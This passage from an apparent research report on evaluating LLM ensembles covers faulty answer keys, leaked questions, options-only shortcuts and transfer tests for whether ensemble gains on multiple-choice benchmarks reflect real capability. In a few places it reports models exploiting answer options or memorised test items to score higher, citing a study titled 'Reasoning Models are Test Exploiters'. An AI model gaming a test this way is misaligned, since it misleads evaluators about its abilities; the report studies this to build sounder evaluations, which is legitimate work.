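A corrected subset such as MMLU-Redux is the simplest control for wrong keys and takes no extra work to run. But it has fewer questions, about 5,190 of them sound, so if 10% of answers change, the smallest gain a tester can reliably detect rises from 0.7 points on full MMLU to 1.2. Yun and colleagues reported gains of 0.50 and 1.03 points on MMLU-Redux, both below that level. A corrected subset also doesn't control for leaks or shortcuts, and corrections can introduce new faults, as the extra options in MMLU-Pro did.

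For tests without a corrected version, researchers have tried to find faulty questions from patterns in models' answers. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for questions that models with better scores on the rest of the test are no more likely to answer correctly. Of 50 questions flagged this way on a benchmark, up to 84% had real faults. But such methods also miss many faults. In *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), signals based on models' probabilities caught only two to four of nine faults that the MMLU-Redux experts had found.

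*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six of 165 GPQA Diamond questions because weak models guessed while strong models agreed on an answer other than the key. A wrong key would produce this pattern, but so would a hard question with a correct key and a tempting wrong answer. No expert has yet determined which explanation applies to each of the six.

Testers can afford an expert check if they limit it to questions on which the ensemble and its best member gave different answers. Where both gave the same answer, they get the same mark even if the key is wrong. The check has to include questions that both got wrong in different ways, because a corrected key could make one of the two answers right. GPQA paid experts almost $100 an hour and allowed about 15 minutes per check. At that rate, checking 25 such questions on GPQA Diamond would cost about $600, whereas checking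 all of MMLU would cost about $350,000. The experts should not know which system gave which answer. One expert's opinion still doesn't settle a question on which specialists disagree.

### Leaked questions

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Developers rarely publish that data, so testers need indirect evidence. Balepur and colleagues searched the web for up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks and used GPT-5 to check whether the results contained the question itself, not just the relevant fact. They then compared ten models' average accuracy on the questions found online with their average accuracy on the rest.

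| Test | Found online | Accuracy, found | Accuracy, not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45% | 85% | 75% |
| ARC | 39% | 90% | 87% |
| CommonsenseQA | 6% | 74% | 78% |
| SuperGPQA | 6% | 47% | 48% |
| PIQA | 5% | 90% | 91% |

Questions from real exams turn up online most often, usually on flashcard and tutoring sites. The share of questions found online is 24% for MMLU-Pro and 44% for MMLU-Redux, which corrects MMLU's answer keys but reuses its questions.

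The ten-point difference on MMLU could come from memorization, but questions that many students practise may also be easier. On ARC the difference is only three points. On the other three tests in the table, the models scored one to four points lower on the questions found online, though there were few of them. Leaving out these questions didn't change the order of the ten models. An ensemble and its best member are usually much closer in score than those ten models are to each other, so a small effect of leaks could still matter.

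The search also misses leaks. It found 0% of the sampled HellaSwag questions, to the nearest percent, but the validation questions and answers are free to download, and a developer may have collected them with other files. Human searchers confirmed 86% of the matches the search reported, but they also found many questions online that it had missed.

### How an ensemble pools leaked answers

Ensemble members trained on different data may have memorized different questions. Combining the members can then raise the score, just as combining different knowledge would.

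Suppose one member has memorized the answer to a four-option question and gives it a probability of 0.99. Two other members have no idea and give every option 0.25. The average for the memorized answer is

$$\frac{0.99 + 0.25 + 0.25}{3} \approx 0.50,$$

and each of the other options gets about 0.17. Averaging therefore picks the memorized answer every time. In a majority vote, the two uninformed members choose at random. They agree on the same wrong option 19% of the time and outvote the first member. In another 38% of cases all three choose differently, and a random tie-break picks the memorized answer a third of the time. Overall, the vote gives the memorized answer in 56% of cases.

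Averaging doesn't always keep a leaked answer. If the other two members each give 0.80 to the same wrong option and 0.05 to the memorized one, the wrong option wins with an average of 0.53 to 0.36. Leaks affect averaging most when the other members are unsure, which is also when real specialist knowledge would help most.

Memorized answers could add a lot to an ensemble's gain over its members. Suppose three members have each memorized a different tenth of a test and get 60% of the remaining questions right, so each scores 64%. If the ensemble recovers every memorized answer and is no better than its members on the rest, it scores 30% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%. That eight-point gain is larger than most published ensembles achieve, but it involves no improvement on new questions. The members would also seem to complement each other well, because they fail on different questions.

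An easy control is to search for the test questions online and calculate the ensemble's gain separately for those found and not found. The systems don't have to run again, but each half of the test has fewer questions, so small gains are harder to detect. On MMLU, the half not found online is large enough to detect a gain of about 1 point reliably. If the questions found online are easier, they leave less room for improvement, so a larger gain on them would suggest leaked answers. A similar gain in both halves is some evidence that leaks don't explain it, but not proof, because the search misses some leaks.

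Questions written after every member was trained provide the best protection against leaked answers, but adding a newer model to the ensemble can make the whole set unusable. The main drawback is cost, since GPQA needed about two hours of expert time per question, or roughly $200. At that price, detecting a one-point gain when 10% of answers change would take 7,800 questions and cost about $1.6 million. A set of 200 questions would cost $40,000 but reveal only gains above about six points. New questions may also differ in difficulty from the old ones, so the tester has to compare the ensemble with its best member on the new set, not with published scores.

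Rewording existing questions takes much less work, since a language model can do it and a person can check a sample. If the ensemble's gain shrinks on the reworded questions, it probably came partly from recognizing the original text. The test can't detect a model that has learned the answer well enough to recognize the question in other words. Rewording can also make a question easier, harder or wrong. A few answers will change from right to wrong and a few from wrong to right, as they did on the reworded GSM8K problems. Shuffling the options takes even less work, but it detects only models that have memorized the letter of the answer.

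### Answering without the question

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. They trained it on a benchmark's training set, or on half of the test set if the benchmark had no training set, and tested it on items left out of training.

| Test | Chance level | Options only |
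|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | About 11% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | Just over 10% | 34% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

The trained model scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro has more options and is harder for ordinary models. The options that a language model wrote apparently differ in style from the original ones. GoldenSwag, which Chizhov and colleagues made by removing many faulty questions from HellaSwag, was even easier to answer this way.

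These scores show that the options contain clues, but not that models normally use them. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Ensembles with a trained part, such as a router or ranking model, are more at risk because that part can learn the clues when it is trained on a benchmark's questions and options.

Models can also get a high options-only score more legitimately, by working out the missing question from the options. Balepur and colleagues gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet only the options and took a majority vote, which got 83% right on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. But the models also had to guess the missing question, and they usually guessed it correctly, so they had in effect answered it. They found the right answer without working out the question on only 6% of TruthfulQA questions, compared with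 about 10% on MMLU, 20% on PIQA and 23% on Social IQa.

Voting doesn't remove a shortcut that the members share, and it can make the ensemble follow the shortcut more consistently. Suppose three members can't answer a set of four-option questions. In each question one option stands out, and it is right 60% of the time. Each member chooses that option 80% of the time and otherwise picks another at random. Each member alone scores 51%. The vote picks the option that stands out over 90% of the time and scores 56%, a gain of more than five points that the ensemble would make even if its members saw only the options.

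To check whether shortcuts explain an ensemble's gain, a tester can run the ensemble and its best member on the answer options alone. This requires one extra run of each system, usually with less compute because the prompts are shorter. If the ensemble has no lead without the questions, shortcuts probably don't explain its gain. If it still leads, shortcuts may explain some of the gain, but the tester can't find out how much by subtracting the options-only lead from the normal one. A model may ignore a clue when it can read the question, and some of its options-only answers come from correctly guessing what the question was.

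Removing the options eliminates these shortcuts. Chandak and colleagues had models write their own answers to GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro questions and used another model to compare the answers with the key. This cost no more than the multiple-choice test, since models wrote less without options. Scores on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20 points, and the best of the 2025 models they tested reached only about 60%, which would give an ensemble room to improve. Part of the fall may come from losing the chance to guess or to check a result against the options, though checking is a legitimate use of them. Many questions also make no sense without their options. Only 126 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions were specific enough to answer without options and had a single right answer, and with 126 questions a tester can reliably detect only gains of about eight points or more.

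## Judging what the gain shows about capability beyond the test

Even if an ensemble's gain doesn't depend on faulty answer keys, leaked questions or shortcuts, it is still a gain on one kind of test. Researchers may use it to support three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The ensemble scores better in this format | A gain over a fairly chosen best member on new questions of the same kind |
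| The ensemble expresses its members' knowledge more reliably | The gain remains without options or with new wording, and members already gave the right answer some of the time |
| The ensemble solves problems that no member can solve | Right answers to questions that every member fails in many fresh attempts |

Multiple-choice scores can't establish that an ensemble solves problems beyond its members, because lucky guesses leave hardly any questions that every member always gets wrong. Voting and routing can't solve such problems on any test, since they only choose among the members' answers and so can't exceed oracle accuracy. Debate, merging and token-level averaging could in principle. For example, if one member knows who directed a film and another knows where that director was born, a debate could combine the two facts to answer a question neither could answer alone.

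### The same questions without options

Scores fall sharply when researchers remove the answer options, and some models change rank. When Chandak and colleagues removed the options from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, Gemma-3 27B dropped several places on MMLU-Pro and Llama 4 Scout dropped on GPQA Diamond. Small commercial models such as GPT-4.1 Nano rose, perhaps because their developers optimize them for chat. The format also affects which questions a model gets right. On hard mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B's multiple-choice marks agreed only weakly with its marks for written answers (0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In 85% of the disagreements, the model was right only when it had options.

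Other studies found more stable rankings. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that most models ranked in much the same order with and without answer options on a filtered version of MMLU-Pro, although the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 chat models did unusually well without them. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on 150 news questions, with and without options. Accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 70% without options, but comparisons between the chatbots gave the same results.

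These results are compatible if changing the test format might erase small differences between models but not large ones. An ensemble usually scores within a few points of its best member, so the ranking of the two is among the least certain.

*From Small to Large* reports the largest of these comparisons, with twelve models and 2,576 medical questions. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when the answer options were removed. MedGemma 27B, which Google trained for medicine, scored about one point above Mistral Large 3 with options but, judging by the published costs per correct answer, about nine points below it without them. Weighting models' votes by their multiple-choice results would therefore give MedGemma too much influence on written answers.

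Part of any such fall is just the loss of lucky guesses. Raman and two colleagues correct for this in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025). If a model scores $A_{\text{with}}$ with $K$ options and $A_{\text{without}}$ without them, the part of its score that depends on the options is

$$E = A_{\text{with}} - \left(A_{\text{without}} + \frac{1 - A_{\text{without}}}{K}\right).$$

The score in brackets is what the model would get by guessing whenever it couldn't answer. For the medical questions that score is 63.2%, so guessing explains about 12 points of the fall and leaves 19 unexplained.

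By the same reasoning, a real gain in knowledge from an ensemble should grow slightly when the answer options are removed. If an ensemble knows the answers to four more questions in 100 than its best member, and both guess at random on the rest, it gains three points when each question has four options and four points when there are none. Guessing therefore doesn't explain a gain that shrinks when the options are removed.

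Raman and colleagues compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they had none. Reasoning models were sometimes right with options and wrong without them, and choosing the option closest to their own answer explained only about 23% of these cases. Strict marking may account for part of the difference, since the written answers were checked by a program that did not use a language model.

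Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to performance without options if the models finished reasoning before they saw the options. This suggests an easy way to test an ensemble. Each member reasons and writes an answer, then sees the options and picks a letter without further reasoning, so the votes are still easy to count. The test doesn't suit models that always reason before replying, because they can work backwards from the options when they pick a letter.

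Adding options is a less drastic change. *LEXam* (2025) tested seven models on law exam questions with 4 to 32 options. DeepSeek-V3 led GPT-4o by 4.8 points with four options but trailed it by 5.8 points with 32 options.

### Voting without a list

No published study appears to have tested one ensemble on the same questions both with and without answer options. *From Small to Large* reports its twelve-model vote only with options.

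Theory doesn't settle whether voting would help more or less without a list of answer choices. Wrong answers can then spread over many possibilities, which favours the right one. Suppose 8 of a model's 20 sampled answers are right, and a vote uses 9 of the 20, chosen at random. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) calculates that the vote is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong answers are identical and 97.8% if they all differ.

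Voting can work even when there are many possible answers. If each member is right 40% of the time, the right answer will get several votes however many wrong answers exist. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) argues the opposite, that voting fails in this case because voters hardly ever agree. But its calculation assumes that voters choose evenly among all the possibilities, which is true only of models that know nothing about the question. The practical difficulty is recognizing that differently worded answers match. *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) could hold a vote on one such test only by counting phrases that the answers had in common.

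The available measurements don't isolate the effect of multiple-choice options. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, 9.95% of three-model ensembles beat their best member on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.61% on MuSiQue, a test with written answers based on supplied documents. The gap was similar for the 19 models that took both tests. But the tests had different questions, and the study counted a vote as right only if at least two members were right, which gives no credit for right answers that win because the wrong ones differ from one another.

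*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested voting in both formats, though on different questions. The study told 13 small open-weight models to answer before explaining. On GSM8K, where models write a number, a single answer scored 34.3% on average and a vote over five answers scored 34.1%. Voting also added almost nothing on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and ARC. Each model's most common answer was usually the one it gave on a single try, so voting rarely changed the answer. Models that reason before answering vary more in their answers, so voting may help them more than these results suggest.

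### Being right every time

An ensemble that adds no new knowledge can still be useful if it makes fewer occasional mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models make such mistakes on easy tasks, like counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The test has 136 families of four similar prompts, and each model answered every prompt six times. More than half of the 544 prompts include an image.

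The strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers. If $c$ of the six runs on a prompt were right, the chance that four runs drawn from them are all right is

$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}.$$

This is 1 for six right answers but only 1/3 for five. Multiplying the values for the four prompts gives the family's score.

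| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Right four times in four | Whole family right, 16 in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged 86% on whole families. The prompts are harder than a random sample of easy tasks because the researchers kept only those that some model had failed. One person working without tools answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly.

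Voting can raise the family score a great deal without extending what a model can do. Suppose each answer has an independent 97% chance of being right, so all 16 answers are right in 61% of families. If each answer is instead a vote over three fresh runs, accuracy per answer rises only to 99.7%, but the share of fully correct families rises to 96%.

Repeated voting doesn't help if the model fails the same prompts every time. A model that always fails 3% of prompts and always passes the rest also scores 97% on one try. It answers every prompt correctly in about 89% of families, with or without a vote.

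On average across 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to answers that varied between attempts and half to prompts that a model failed every time, but the split differs between models. GPT-6.2 Astra scores only 0.4 points higher when one correct answer per prompt is enough than when every answer must be correct, so a vote over its own answers could correct very little. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the difference is 31 points.

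A different model could correct Astra's repeated errors only if it fails on other prompts. That is far from certain, since 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt about spatial relations, and visual mistakes made up 73% of all wrong answers. The study didn't test ensembles, but it found a strong alternative to them, which is to have a single model reason for longer. This raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's family score from 35.3% to 67.6%. Reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

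Measuring an ensemble's consistency takes many runs. For a nine-member vote, 16 ensemble answers per family require 144 member answers, and a fair comparison gives the best member 144 answers too. *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025) describes a further control, in which one model answers three rewordings of a question and the final answer is chosen by a vote over its three answers. If this does as well as a vote of three different models, using different models wasn't necessary.

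It also helps to report how often all the answers agree and how often unanimous answers are right. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports both for eight presentations of each question. Agreement alone can mislead. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting over repeated answers was harmful on 56.6% of GPQA Diamond questions for one small model and 65.7% for another.

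### Problems that no member can solve

*FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combines several models that check answers and uses them to pick one of many samples, including on Humanity's Last Exam and olympiad mathematics. Its accuracy can't exceed the samples' oracle accuracy, which is the share of questions with at least one correct sample.

Averaging numbers can produce an answer that no member gave. Estimates of 100 and 10,000, for example, have a geometric mean of 1,000, which may be closer to the truth than either. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests of rough numerical estimates, five small models from different families did better together than any did alone. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions, but it doesn't show that the team can reason in a new way. Averaging samples from one model reduced the error by only about 6%, because the samples shared most of it.

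Debate could raise accuracy by combining models' knowledge in a new way, or just by giving each model another chance to reason. When the 13 models revised their GSM8K answers after reading one teammate's answers, accuracy rose by 26.5 points, compared with 26.6 points with 29 teammates. If the models had been combining different ideas, more teammates should have helped. The models had first answered without reasoning, so much of the gain probably came from reasoning on the second attempt.

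A fair test starts with questions that have no answer options and that no member has answered correctly in, say, 24 attempts each. A member might still be able to answer such a question correctly up to 12% of the time and have been unlucky. The tester therefore has to give the members fresh attempts at the same questions, with as much computation as the ensemble gets, and compare their results with the ensemble's. Otherwise the ensemble gets credit for answers that a member would have found on the next try.

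### When preference ratings and exam scores disagree

Preference ratings record which of two replies a person or a judging model picks as better. A Mixture-of-Agents system can earn a good rating by writing a clearer or fuller reply with the same facts, so a good rating would be consistent with its failure to beat the best single model on MMLU-Pro in the ModelSwitch experiments. Length is a likely confounder, since the ranking model in Yao and colleagues' tests usually chose the longer answer. If a system beats its rival on preference but not on exams, the tester can shorten its merged reply to the length of the rival's and have someone check the facts in both.

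Voting on answer letters may raise an ensemble's exam score. But users who want an explanation still need one member to write it, and that member may have voted for an option that lost.

Routers raise the same problem, because training on preferences teaches a router which model people like, while training on exams teaches it which model is right. Fowler and colleagues used only tests with automatically checkable answers, so their estimates don't cover preferences. Even among those tests, the possible gain varied widely. A perfect router would remove 82.7% of the best model's errors on GPQA Diamond but only 13.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where models carry out tasks on a computer. The Terminal-Bench figure may be too low because the router had to use one model for each whole task. Still, a large possible gain on exam questions is a poor predictor of the gain on other work.

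### The case for exam gains

The best general argument that exam gains show capability beyond the test is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *From Small to Large* supports this. The larger of two models from the same company led by 10.1 points on average when questions included answer options, and by 13.4 when they didn't. The exam format therefore understated the larger models' advantage.

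This argument works for large differences between single models, but it is weak for small ensemble gains. Suppose many models take two tests, their scores on each have a standard deviation of 12 points, and the correlation between the tests is 0.95. Predictions from one test to the other would still typically miss by

$$12 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.95^2} = 3.7 \text{ points},$$

which is more than most ensembles gain. The correlation also comes from single models, whereas a vote may gain through something specific to the format, such as a short list of possible answers. Ali's average pair of models lost accuracy on digital forensics, even though many of the same pairs gained on exam questions.

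When the real task is itself multiple choice, such as assigning a support request to one of eight departments, a gain on multiple-choice questions is what the user wants, and it doesn't matter whether the gain would remain without answer options. Such tasks are a minority of what people ask chatbots to do. Raman and colleagues cite a study that found they made up 7.2% of requests in a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations.

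A list of labels in real use may also lack the right answer, which almost never happens in an exam. Raman and colleagues replaced the right option in some questions with a statement that no other option was correct. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose that statement only 58% of the time when it was true. If several members tend to pick the nearest wrong label instead, a vote will make this mistake more often.

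### Transfer tests

Each of these tests compares the ensemble with its best member at equal cost.

| Test | If the gain remains | If the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the options | It doesn't depend on the list | It probably came from choosing among options |
| Replace some right options with "no other option is correct" | The ensemble can cope with incomplete lists | It needs the right answer to be on the list |
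| Repeat each question in four wordings and count only families with every answer right | The ensemble is more dependable | It gains on average but still fails unpredictably |
| Use open questions that members failed in many attempts, and let them try again | It may solve problems that its members can't | It only selects or stabilizes their answers |
| Use a sample of the intended work | It is useful for that work, whatever the cause | The exam gain is no reason to use it there |

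Finding no gain is informative only if the sample is large enough to detect one. If 10% of answers change between right and wrong, the 493 MMLU-Pro questions that Chandak and colleagues' annotators approved for use without options can reliably detect only gains of about four points or more. Raman and colleagues' automatic filter kept 7,130 MMLU-Pro questions, enough to detect a gain of about one point, but some of them can't be marked without options. A tester who can run only one of these tests should use a sample of the intended work, because its result applies directly to the decision even if the reason for the gain remains unknown.
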